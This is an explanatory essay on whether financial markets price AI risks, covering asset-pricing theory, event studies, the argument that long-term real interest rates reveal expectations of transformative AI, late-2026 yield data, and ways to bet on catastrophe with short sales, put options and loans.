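# Whether Financial Markets Price the Risks of AI, and How Retail Investors Discuss Them

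## What it means for a market to price AI risk

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and a bond is a claim on fixed future payments. The prices of both depend on what investors expect of the future, and since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 a good part of those expectations has concerned artificial intelligence (AI). Economists have therefore begun to use share prices and interest rates as evidence of whether investors expect AI to raise growth, ruin some companies, bring on regulation or, at the extreme, end human life. Retail investors, individuals who trade their own money, argue about the same things on forums such as Reddit's r/wallstreetbets, StockTwits and Seeking Alpha.

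Prices are more appealing evidence than opinions because investors lose money when they are wrong. A commentary in The Japan Times made this argument, noting that predictions about AI range from abundance to extinction and nobody can yet say which is right. If investors thought AI might transform the economy, it argued, asset prices should show it. Its example was the chip designer Nvidia, whose market value had passed $4 trillion. That valuation is a fairly clear sign that investors expect large profits.

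It is hard to tell from a share price how much danger investors see. On 18 November 2026, investors paid $83 a share for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in a sale that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). Anthropic had warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The $83 price is compatible with buyers disbelieving the warning, ignoring it, or believing it and buying anyway.

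### Four risks under one name

AI risk, broadly, is any way in which AI could cause loss. People who use the phrase about markets usually mean something narrower, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Commercial risk is the chance that AI earns too little to justify what investors have paid. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) highlights examples from the company's prospectus. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, some with minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly.

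Displacement risk is the chance that AI works well and takes business from existing firms, such as a software company whose customers start to write their own programs. It is easy to confuse with commercial risk because both can make technology shares fall, and a headline about "AI fears" could refer to either. But investors who sell for fear of displacement have become more impressed by AI, while those who fear a commercial flop have become less impressed.

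Legal and safety risk covers accidents, lawsuits, regulation and disputes with governments. Nolan describes how the US Department of War designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A share price reflects such costs only to the extent that the company bears them. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital's loss affects the developer's shareholders only if it leads to a court judgment, a new law or lost customers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing covers risks to shareholders at great length and risks to everyone else only thinly.

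Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, with extinction as the extreme case. Investors survive a commercial failure, the displacement of a firm or a fine, and other investors often profit from it. Extinction is an unusual case in the theory of prices because nobody would be left to hold assets.

### Payoffs and the discount factor

In that theory, the price of a claim today is its expected payoff, weighted by a discount factor:

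price = E[M × Y]

Y is what the claim pays, M is the discount factor, and E is an average over possible future states of the world, weighted by their probability. The discount factor is what investors pay today for one unit of consumption in a given state, adjusted for how likely that state is. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013) explains that the formula follows from a weak assumption, the absence of arbitrage, meaning that nobody can make unlimited money without taking any risk, and that the same M applies to every asset.

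M differs between states because money is worth more to people when they are short of it. Suppose that a depression and a boom each have a 10 percent chance, and that M is 1.5 in the depression and 0.5 in the boom. A claim that pays 100 only in the depression costs 0.1 × 1.5 × 100, or 15. A claim that pays 100 only in the boom costs 5. The first price is three times the second even though the events are equally likely, so nobody can infer a probability from a price alone. Campbell (2014), in *Empirical Asset Pricing*, uses the economist Paul Samuelson's term "util-prob" for this combination of an event's probability and how badly investors would want the money.

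If investors require a return of 3 percent a year, a claim that pays 100 in ten years is worth 100 / 1.03¹⁰, or about 74.4. Suppose they then come to think there is a 10 percent chance that nobody will be alive to collect. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) sets M to zero in such states, on the assumption that investors place no value today on payments after human extinction. If the worlds with survivors otherwise look as they did before, the claim is worth 0.9 × 74.4, or about 67.0.

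A second claim, on the profits that some company will pay out on the same day, cost 50 before the change of belief. It too loses a tenth of its value and now costs 45. The safe claim was 1.49 times as expensive as the risky one, and it still is. The same goes for every claim due on that date, whether on a government, a chip maker or a chain of bakeries. Andrews and Farboodi write this as a ratio of two prices:

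price of Y / price of Y′ = E[M × Y | M > 0] / E[M × Y′ | M > 0]

The bar means "given that", so both averages cover only states in which M is above zero. The chance of extinction cancels out of the numerator and denominator, so comparing the prices of claims that fall due at the same time reveals nothing about it, however large it is.

The result does not hold across dates or for disasters that people survive. If the danger persisted at 10 percent a decade, a claim due in thirty years would lose about 27 percent of its value, so distant claims would fall relative to near ones, though any ordinary rise in interest rates has the same effect. In an AI-caused depression, bonds may keep paying, and M is high instead of zero because the survivors are poor, so safe claims gain relative to risky ones. Andrews and Farboodi also point out that M could be zero because the world is so rich that nobody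 would pay anything for a little more.

News about AI will rarely affect only investors' estimates of extinction risk. Investors who learn that very capable AI is closer than they thought may raise both their estimate of the danger and the profits they expect AI companies to make if humanity survives. AI shares then rise relative to bonds, and the comparison reflects only the higher expected profits. This explains much of what seems puzzling about the Anthropic sale. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, Nolan reports. A buyer who accepted the 25 percent figure and, as a simplification, assumed that all the danger came before the first payout could still pay $83 for a share worth about $111 if humanity survives. Other shares and long bonds would lose about the same proportion of their value, so the warning would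 give that buyer some reason to spend the money now but little reason to buy a different share.

### The efficient market hypothesis

The pricing formula connects prices with whatever investors believe, sensible or not. The efficient market hypothesis adds that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can use it to earn excess returns, meaning more than a fair reward for the risk taken. Eugene Fama, the economist who gave the idea its standard form in 1970, distinguished three versions by what counts as available: past prices only, all public information, or private information as well. The public-information version matters most for AI. Under it, prices reflect benchmark scores, model releases and prospectuses, but they need not reflect what a laboratory's staff know about an unreleased model, so investors can still be surprised when that information comes out.

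The efficient-market hypothesis fits the evidence well over days and weeks. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes from decades of tests that short-run returns are so hard to predict that hardly any profit is left after trading costs. The hypothesis fits less well over years. Robert Shiller found in 1981 that American share prices had swung far more than later dividends could justify, assuming a constant discount rate. The ratio of dividends to prices also accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in excess returns over one year, but 60 percent over five. So shares may respond to a model release within the day while AI shares in general stay priced too high, or too low, for years.

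Prices can stay wrong for several reasons. Investors as a group may be too hopeful or too frightened. Traders who notice the error may be unable to do much about it, because to bet against an overpriced share they have to borrow it, sell it, and cover the fees and losses until the price falls, which can take longer than their money lasts. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage, and some of the best evidence for them comes from parent companies that the stock market valued at less than the internet subsidiaries they partly owned. Investors also have very little to learn from when they price the effects of AI, because they have seen many thousands of earnings announcements but never an economy transformed by AI.

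To call a return excessive, one needs a theory of what a fair return would have been, so every test of market efficiency also tests that theory. If the test fails, the market may be inefficient or the theory may be wrong. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, and it applies to the best-known argument about AI and markets. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) observed that long-term interest rates were low and offered two readings: transformative AI (AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or on human survival) is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come. The joint-hypothesis problem adds a third possibility, that the theory linking AI to interest rates is wrong.

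### Yields and TIPS

That argument relies on bonds because a safe bond pays the same amount in every outcome where investors survive to receive it. Its price therefore depends only on the discount factor, whereas a share price can fall either because investors expect lower profits or because they discount the same profits more heavily.

Bond traders talk about yields more than prices. A yield is the annual return on a bond held to maturity, and for a bond with a single payment it is (payment / price)^(1/years) − 1. The yield rises when the price falls, so the ten-year claim yields 3 percent at a price of 74.4 and about 4.1 percent at 67.0. The increase of roughly one percentage point is close to the yearly chance of extinction in the example, since 10 percent over a decade is a little more than 1 percent a year. Expectations of faster growth also push yields up, so a rise alone does not show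 danger. Most movements are far smaller, and traders count them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

An ordinary US Treasury bond pays a fixed number of dollars, so buyers demand a yield that covers the inflation they expect. The Treasury also issues TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities), whose payments rise with inflation. Their yield is therefore a real interest rate, meaning the rate after subtracting expected inflation. If a ten-year Treasury yields 4.5 percent and a ten-year TIPS yields 2 percent, the difference of 2.5 percentage points is roughly the inflation that investors expect, plus some compensation for their uncertainty about it. TIPS still carry some risk because the inflation adjustment is imperfect and the government could default.

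Having both kinds of bond is also useful because the risk of extinction reduces the value of a Treasury and a TIPS with the same maturity date by the same fraction. If only that risk has changed, the ratio of their prices should stay the same. Andrews and Farboodi use this ratio to test whether changing beliefs about extinction, or about a world of limitless plenty, could fully explain a movement in yields.

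### Event studies

The level of a price mixes together everything investors believe. Researchers who want to know the effect of one piece of news look at the change around its date, and compare it with how the price would normally have moved. The standard guide to this method, the event study, is MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*. The quantity of interest is the abnormal return, the share's actual return minus its normal one, and the usual estimate of the normal return comes from the market's movement:

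normal return = alpha + beta × market return

Beta measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and alpha is the share's average return apart from the market's movement, which is close to zero over a single day. The researcher estimates both from an earlier period, such as 120 trading days, and leaves out the days around the event so that the news does not affect the estimates. Suppose a software company's share has a beta of 1.5 and falls 5 percent on the day a rival AI product appears, while the market falls 1 percent. The share would normally have fallen 1.5 percent, so the abnormal return is −5 − (−1.5), or −3.5 percent. If the market is efficient and nothing else happened to the company that day, the news reduced its value by 3.5 percent.

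Stock prices respond only to the part of news that investors did not expect, because what they expected is already in the price. For this reason, MacKinlay's worked example sorts 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies into good, bad and neutral news by comparing profits with analysts' forecasts. Similarly, a powerful new AI model may not move prices if it is as powerful as investors expected.

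Subtracting the market's movement can also hide a risk shared by all firms, which matters a great deal for AI. If news makes extinction more likely and takes 2 percent off every share, the market falls 2 percent and a share with a beta of 1 has an abnormal return of zero. A share with a beta of 1.5 has an abnormal return of plus 1 percent, because its expected loss was 3 percent. An event study of individual shares can detect displacement or a lawsuit, which harm some firms and spare others, but it is the wrong tool for measuring a danger common to all of them.

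Price moves are also hard to attribute to AI when several pieces of news arrive close together. On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Anyone who looked only at bond prices that week could easily have attributed the effects of the bank failure to AI. In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th and Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th. One day's prices cannot separate the effects of events this close together. Newspapers still offer explanations the next morning, with varying confidence. *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (Baker, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) examined next-day newspaper accounts of large moves in 19 national stock markets. It classified the moves by their reported cause and by how clear the explanation was, with a separate category for moves that had no explanation.

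Researchers can reduce the influence of unrelated news by averaging over many events on different dates, so that its effects tend to cancel out. This method goes back to a 1969 study of stock splits by Fama and three colleagues, and it works as long as other news does not regularly coincide with the events. Researchers must also choose how many days around each event to include. Outside testers often get a new AI model before the public does (the evaluation group METR had GPT-4.5 a week early, according to Andrews and Farboodi), so prices may start to move before the release. A longer window captures more of that early movement, but also more of the effects of unrelated news.

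## What long-term interest rates say about growth or extinction

The level of interest rates may also be informative, even when there is no news for investors to react to. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their argument in January 2023, the US 30-year real rate had ended 2022 at 1.6 percent, after averaging 0.7 percent. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of minus 2.4 percent, so its buyers accepted a loss of purchasing power over half a century. The three economists argued that investors would have demanded far higher real rates if they had expected AI to transform the world within those decades.

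The argument rests on two possible outcomes of transformative AI. Aligned AI, which pursues goals that match human values, would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times its usual rate. Unaligned AI would kill everyone. People who expect either outcome within ten years have less reason to save, because they expect to be very rich or dead by the time they could spend the money. When people save less, borrowers compete for less money and real interest rates rise. Long-term rates were low, so either transformative AI was far off or investors were wrong.

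Chow and colleagues lean towards trusting investors, partly because traders have sometimes worked out unannounced facts. After the United States made its 1954 hydrogen bomb tests public, the share price of lithium producers rose 461 percent, although the government had not disclosed that the bombs used lithium. This example is weaker support than it seems, because some people already knew about the lithium, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. A mistake about a date thirty years away can also go uncorrected for a long time.

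The authors have revised the work several times. The first full paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), followed in November 2023 with more theory and new data, and recommended monitoring real rates. The abstract of the December 2024 version, by then titled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, kept the claim that both futures would raise rates a great deal. The June 2026 version also covers cases in which rates would not rise, according to Andrews and Farboodi. Greater uncertainty can lower rates, and an appendix lists models in which faster growth leaves them flat or lowers them.

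### Four parts of a real interest rate

The formula behind the argument follows from the pricing rule, price = E[M × Y]. For a bond that pays one unit of consumption next year, Y is 1, so the price is simply the average of M, the discount factor. Three things determine M. People value next year's consumption a little less merely because it comes later, at a rate ρ (impatience). With probability d nobody is alive to consume anything, and M is zero. And an extra unit is worth less to people who already have more. If consumption grows by a factor G, the value of an extra unit changes by a factor of G to the power −γ, where γ is risk aversion. The price is therefore

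price = e^(−ρ) × (1 − d) × E[G^(−γ)]

Suppose the logarithm of G follows a bell curve with mean g and variance v. Taking logarithms of the price, and using the fact that −ln(1 − d) is close to d when d is small, gives the real interest rate:

r = ρ + d + γg − ½γ²v

Impatience and the annual chance of extinction affect the interest rate in the same way, so Chow and colleagues count the chance of extinction as part of impatience. A 1 percent annual chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate.

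The growth term depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. With γ at 1, doubling people's consumption halves what an extra unit is worth to them; with γ at 2, it cuts the value to a quarter. A higher γ therefore means people need a higher interest rate to save for a future in which they expect to be richer.

The last term is negative because of precautionary saving. People who are unsure about the future worry more about being poor than they look forward to being rich, so they save more, which lowers interest rates. In ordinary times the effect is tiny. If growth varies by 2 percentage points around its mean and γ is 1, the term subtracts 0.02 of a percentage point. If growth varies by 10 points and γ is 3, it subtracts 4.5 points, enough to offset the effect of a great deal of expected growth.

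Without the uncertainty term, the formula implies that much faster growth would bring much higher real interest rates. Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1 percent and γ at 1, and calculated that a rise in growth from 2 to 30 percent would lift the real rate from 3 to 31 percent. Real rates in their data had never passed 5 percent. But the calculation assumes investors have a certainty about the boom that hardly anyone has.

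### What a 30-year bond can reveal

If impatience is 0.5 percent, risk aversion is 1 and growth is 1.5 percent, the real rate is 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 2 percent, ignoring ordinary uncertainty. At that rate, compounded continuously, a bond that pays 100 in thirty years costs 54.9.

Now suppose investors come to see a 20 percent chance of extinction before the bond matures. Its price falls by a fifth, to 43.9, and its yield rises by about three quarters of a percentage point, to about 2.7 percent.

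A 20 percent chance of 30 percent annual growth has almost the same effect. If the boom began immediately, people would consume more than 2,000 times as much after thirty years, and an extra unit of consumption would be worth almost nothing to them. The yield is again about 2.7 percent, even if the boom starts halfway through the bond's life. If the boom starts five years before the bond matures, the yield is 2.5 percent.

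A bond's price depends on the average value of a future unit of consumption, and nearly all of that value lies in the worlds where AI changed little. Investors who do not know which world they will live in still want savings for the ordinary one. Averaging growth first and using the result for g therefore overstates the interest rate. For example, a 20 percent chance of 30 percent growth and an 80 percent chance of 1.5 percent growth average 7.2 percent, which would give a rate of 7.7 percent.

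More generally, if such an event has probability p of happening before a bond matures in T years, it can add at most −ln(1 − p) / T to the bond's yield.

| Chance before the bond matures | Most it can add to a 10-year yield | Most it can add to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20 percent | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50 percent | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
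| 90 percent | 23 points | 7.7 points |

Chow and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in their main estimate. They used the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's yearly probabilities of transformative AI, which start at 2 percent, rise to 4 percent, and imply about a 63 percent chance over thirty years. They assumed a 15 percent chance that the AI would be unaligned. Their model then gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9 percent, against 2.8 percent with no prospect of transformative AI. Raising the chance of unaligned AI from zero to 100 percent moves the rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent, so even a perfect reading of interest rates would not distinguish utopia from extinction. Lower forecasts of transformative AI have smaller effects: a 20 percent chance by 2043 adds 1.1 percentage points, and a 10 percent chance adds 0.5.

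The post's largest estimated rate increases come from forecasts that transformative AI will arrive very soon. A 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2027 adds 13 percentage points to the 30-year interest rate, and a 50 percent chance by 2032 adds 6.5. Both examples assume that the yearly chance stays the same afterwards, which makes transformative AI about 98 percent likely within thirty years in the first case and 87 percent in the second. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance that AI transforms the world by 2027, and otherwise expects it to stall for good, should expect an increase of at most 2.3 points. Ten-year bonds are better evidence against forecasts of early arrival, because the same 50 percent chance could add nearly 7 points to their yield.

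A harder problem is knowing what the rate would have been without AI. The authors' model puts it at 2.8 percent, but the actual 30-year rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. They reply that simple models of this kind are known to overstate the level, and that the three-point difference between the two scenarios matters instead. That is fair as a statement about the model, but nobody can observe both scenarios. Anyone interpreting actual rates has to estimate the rate without AI, and an error of 1.2 points in that estimate is as large as the effect of a 30 percent chance of extinction within thirty years.

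### Disasters that people survive

The argument leaves out a third future, in which AI does terrible damage but most people survive. Investors who fear such a disaster bid up the price of bonds that would still pay the impoverished survivors, so safe interest rates fall.

If the risk in the 30-year example is a 20 percent chance that consumption ends up at half its expected level, rather than extinction, the bond's yield falls from 2 to about 1.4 percent. With risk aversion of 1, a unit of consumption is worth twice as much when consumption is halved, which raises the bond's price by a fifth.

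The effects of the two kinds of catastrophe on the yield can cancel out. If investors see a 10 percent chance of extinction and another 10 percent chance that consumption halves, the first removes a tenth of the bond's value and the second adds a tenth. Despite the combined one-in-five chance of catastrophe, the yield stays at exactly 2 percent, the same as if investors saw no risk of either.

All this assumes that the bond still pays after the disaster. If investors fear that the government would default, or inflate away the value of ordinary bonds, they demand a higher yield instead.

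Chow and colleagues distinguish extinction from disasters that people survive, and point out that most economic research on disasters concerns the second kind. The risk of a survivable disaster explains why shares earn more than bonds, since shares lose much more in a depression. The risk of extinction cannot explain that gap, because extinction would wipe out the value of both.

### Growth, early death and saving in the data

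The growth half of the theory is easier to test, and economists had disagreed about it. Earlier studies often found a weak or negative relation between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi attribute those results to the use of short-term rates, cruder measures of expected inflation, or both. Short-term rates can obscure the relation because a central bank that raises them slows the economy for a while. Past inflation is a crude measure because lenders care about future inflation. In September 2023, US inflation over the previous year was 3.7 percent, but professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent for the year ahead.

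Chow and colleagues measured real interest rates in two ways. They used yields on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and ten other countries. For a larger sample, they subtracted forecasters' ten-year inflation expectations from ordinary ten-year bond yields, using Consensus Economics surveys that covered 89 countries. They adjusted for default risk using the prices of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default. They then compared ten-year real rates with forecasters' growth expectations for the same ten years.

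In roughly 400 observations using inflation-linked bonds, real rates were about 0.6 percentage points higher in countries and at dates where expected growth was one point higher. In the larger sample of around 2,000 observations, the difference was only 0.19 points. The authors trust changes more than levels, because errors in the default adjustment are then more likely to cancel out. Across twelve comparisons of changes, over periods from a few months to five years, a one-point rise in expected growth came with a rise of 0.2 to 1 points in the real rate, averaging 0.53.

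This is decent evidence that growth expectations and real rates move together. It is less useful for inferring one from the other, because expected growth accounted for between 1 and 10 percent of the variation in changes in real rates. The rest came from other causes or measurement error. A planned test using new patents might have shown that growth expectations cause the movement in rates, but that section of the paper was unfinished in November 2023. Growth expectations in these countries also differ by only a few percentage points, so the data include nothing like a jump to 30 percent growth.

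The estimate of 0.53 corresponds to a risk aversion of about one half, lower than the value of 1 in the example. With this lower value, a 20 percent chance of a boom that begins halfway through the bond's life would add 0.6 points to the yield instead of 0.7, and the extinction result would not change.

Investors' beliefs about extinction are much harder to test, since there is no reliable record of how the danger has changed. Chow and colleagues therefore turned to studies of people who learned that they would live longer or die sooner. In Malawi, a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy, and people saved more and spent more on education. In another Malawian study, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about their own survival, and those people invested more in crops and livestock. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which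 shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

These studies show that some people save less because they expect to die, which answers a common doubt about the theory. But a person with Huntington's disease may have children to provide for, whereas extinction would leave no heirs, and one household's saving has no visible effect on the national interest rate.

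The Cold War is the closest example of a shared fear of death, and the evidence from it is mixed. The January 2023 post mentions a few studies in which people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. The November paper describes surveys in which more worried Americans saved more, and a comparison of 19 rich countries in which saving was lower where people were more worried. Either result could fit the theory, because people might expect to survive a nuclear war, which would give them reasons to save as well as reasons not to.

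### Better goods, insecure jobs and a race for wealth

Nicholas Decker, whom the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that economic growth can mean either more of the same goods or new and far better ones. If a dollar will buy much more satisfaction in 2045 than it does today, people have a reason to save it until then, so the expectation of transformative AI could lead to heavy saving and falling interest rates. For instance, a person who expects a treatment for ageing in twenty years would be foolish not to save for it.

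Chow and colleagues consider a version of this objection. They cite work by the economist Philip Trammell in which a steady supply of new goods keeps extra consumption valuable however rich people become, so the prospect of aligned AI leaves real rates unchanged. Rates also stay unchanged if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', because a boom that lifts everyone makes no one feel richer. Chow and colleagues reply that preferences are probably not so extreme, and that the prospect of extinction still raises rates in both cases. The objection therefore weakens the claim that expected growth raises rates, but not the claim that expected extinction does. It also means that investors may expect aligned AI to make people much richer even when rates are low.

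Many people who expect rapid growth do not expect to share in it. A translator or programmer who thinks AI will double national income may also expect it to end their own career, and so save more. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthier investors have more influence on prices, so a small elite that expects to become very rich would still push rates up by saving less. They add that growth of 30 percent a year could hardly happen without benefiting the whole economy.

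The reply works less well if the people who gain from AI own shares and the people who worry about it own bonds. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, modelled roughly that situation in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the baseline version, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the extra return on shares over safe assets grows from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI moves wealth towards people who hold risky assets, while those who set the price of safe bonds may end up consuming less.

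A year earlier, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had reached nearly the opposite result. In its model, households expect AI to take over human labour and the income from it to go to whoever is already wealthy when that happens. Each household therefore wants to own as much capital as possible beforehand. Because capital brings a larger share of the future AI workforce as well as its ordinary return, households will hold it even when the ordinary return is low. Borrowers have to offer enough interest to make up for the share that households give up by lending instead. This competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3 percent to between 10 and 16 percent.

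Under the 2025 model, low rates are even stronger evidence than Chow and colleagues thought that investors do not expect transformative AI, because rates should jump years before the technology exists. Low rates are hardly evidence of this at all under the 2026 model. The models differ in what people expect to happen to wages and wealth, and bond yields alone are not enough to tell which expectation investors hold. The absence of double-digit short-term rates suggests that few investors are competing in the way Maresca described in 2025.

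Interest rates depend on borrowing as well as saving. Halperin added this demand side to the original argument in an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). AI companies are borrowing heavily for data centres, including about $27 billion in a single bond issue by Meta, and he thinks this is probably raising interest rates already. The companies need only expect good profits to borrow this way, so AI could raise rates even if no investor expected 30 percent growth or the end of the world.

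### Real rates in late 2026

Long-term real rates have risen since the argument first appeared. Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent on the day of the interview, the highest in 20 or 25 years. The ten-year real yield was 2.91 percent on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), and four days later Lange reported 2.95 percent in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). Ordinary ten-year Treasuries yielded 5.02 percent on 4 December.

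The March figure almost exactly matches the yield in the worked example with a 20 percent chance of extinction or explosive growth. The formula gives the same yield with no chance of either if expected growth is 2.25 percent instead of 1.5. The 30-year rate had risen by 1.15 percentage points since the end of 2022, about as much as the paper's own model gives for a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043. Several other things have pushed rates up, so the rise does not show that investors now share that forecast.

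Inflation is the most obvious candidate, although higher expected inflation should not by itself raise a TIPS yield. The difference between ordinary and inflation-linked ten-year yields was about 2.2 points on 2 December, which is not alarming. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) compared the two kinds of bond in September and found that most of the rise in ten-year yields since late February was in real rates. Inflation can still raise real rates indirectly, because central banks respond to it. War in the Middle East has disrupted oil supplies, and on 4 December traders saw a roughly 95 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate by a quarter point the following week (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). If investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates high for several years, ten-year real yields rise too.

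Government deficits, like Meta's bonds, can push up interest rates, because a government that borrows more has to attract more savings and may have to pay more for them. In *What Next for r\*?*, Rachel (2025) attributes a fall of about 5 percentage points in the natural rate of interest across advanced economies over half a century to slow changes in the supply of and demand for capital. The natural rate is the real interest rate that balances the two. The fall is more than twice what a 50 percent chance of extinction could add to a 30-year yield.

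Chow and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 2022, when the 30-year real rate rose from −0.4 to 1.6 percent in one year. They judged that inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI, and they were probably right. But in the worked example, a 45 percent chance of extinction within thirty years would also raise the rate by two points. If inflation and war can move rates that far, a real change in investors' expectations about AI could easily go unnoticed.

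News unrelated to AI can move real yields substantially even within a week. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63 percent on 6 November 2026 to 2.91 percent a week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). If fear of extinction alone had caused that rise, investors would have had to raise their estimate of the risk of extinction over the next ten years by about 3 percentage points in seven days. One way to separate the effect of AI from that of other news is to look for changes in yields that recur around many AI releases.

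The level of the real rate does limit how extreme investors' beliefs can be. Suppose the ten-year real rate would be zero without AI, an assumption that favors a large AI effect. AI could then account for all of the 2.91 percent, which would correspond to a 25 percent chance of extinction, or of a boom that starts early, within ten years. With a more ordinary baseline of 2 percent, the chance is about 9 percent. These limits assume that fear of survivable disasters or job loss is not also holding yields down, and the 2026 model shows how much that could matter.

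Halperin claims only that current rates rule out a confident market forecast of around 30 percent growth in the near future, and he calls the argument a simple gut check. He accepts that growth of 5 percent, which would beat the boom of the late 1990s, would be hard to detect in rates. In the worked example, a one-in-five chance of 5 percent growth for the next thirty years adds less than half a percentage point to the yield.

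## Whether anyone can profit by betting on catastrophe

A belief affects prices only if somebody trades on it, and people rarely trade unless they expect to gain. Most bets on extinction would pay out only after the winner had died. Someone who expects extinction therefore needs a trade that pays earlier, either because other investors become alarmed beforehand or because the other party pays upfront.

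### Short sales and crash options

The simplest way to bet against a company is to sell its shares short. A trader who sells a borrowed share for $100 and buys it back at $60 keeps the difference, less fees. The profit comes at the expense of people who held the share while it fell. The trader gains only if the price falls while markets are open, and so would gain nothing if the world ended before the price fell.

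Timing a short sale is especially hard with AI. More capable systems may be both more profitable and more dangerous, so AI shares could keep rising until shortly before a disaster. If an investor shorts a share at $100 and it first rises to $250, the investor is down $150, and the broker will demand more collateral or close the position. The blog Strange Loop Canon gives this as a reason that shorting the market and waiting might fail even for someone who turns out to be right.

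Long-term government bonds are better to bet against in theory, because fear of extinction and hope of a boom both push their yields up. A 30-year bond that costs $54.90 at a real yield of 2 percent would cost $22.30 at 5 percent. Bets against bonds have paid lately. The rise in the US 30-year real rate between the end of 2022 and March 2026 would have cut the real value of a single-payment inflation-linked bond by about 22 percent. Much besides AI pushed rates up, so the profit would not show that the trader was right about AI.

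Buying options limits the loss to the price paid for them. A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. When that price is well below today's, the put is far "out of the money", so it is cheap and pays only in a crash. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen advises people who worry about AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts, and to think of the money as a mistaken insurance policy if they turn out to be wrong.

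Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a put option, the right to sell the index at 60 within a year, costs 50 cents. For $5,000, a buyer gets 10,000 puts. If the index falls to 40, each put is worth $20 and the sellers owe the buyer $200,000. If it falls only to 65, the buyer gets nothing. At these invented prices, the buyer breaks even on average if the index has a 2.5 percent chance each year of falling to 40. Real puts tend to cost more than the odds alone would justify, because people value money most in a crash.

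Cowen was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will probably boost the economy enormously but might kill everyone. A bet against the market would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died. Cowen replies that most of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm well before everyone dies, when the owner of the puts can sell them at a profit. That person can also keep the rest of their savings in shares.

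Many people who worry about AI keep their savings in shares. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) reports that people concerned about AI safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as to buy Nvidia. Some recommend options that pay if the whole market rises quickly. They expect AI to become enormously capable, and for an investor that matters more than the resulting chance of extinction. Cowen calls such bets easy because shares earn a normal return even for people whose views are completely wrong.

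The disagreement is therefore about whether alarm will come before the disaster. Cowen had already addressed this in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), after several people told him that the end would come as a complete surprise. He argued that if markets will not fall even partly in advance, these people are predicting that their own arguments will never persuade the investors whose trades set prices. But persuading investors may not make markets fall, because they may buy Nvidia, as Yglesias's acquaintances did. And if the disaster really is sudden, no put option will pay out. Strange Loop Canon was at first sceptical of that excuse but came to accept that someone who can say neither what will happen nor when has very little to bet on.

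### Borrowing and saving less

A loan solves the timing problem, because the lender pays on the first day. Suppose a woman who sees a 20 percent chance of extinction within ten years borrows $100,000 at a real interest rate of 5 percent, with everything due at the end. If the world survives, she owes 100,000 × 1.05¹⁰, or about $162,900 in today's money. Otherwise she repays nothing. Her expected repayment is 0.8 × 162,900, or about $130,300, so the effective annual rate is

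1.05 × 0.8^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 2.7 percent

The same loan looks very different to people with other beliefs.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Expected repayment | Effective annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $161,300 | 4.9 percent |
| 10 percent | $146,600 | 3.9 percent |
| 20 percent | $130,300 | 2.7 percent |
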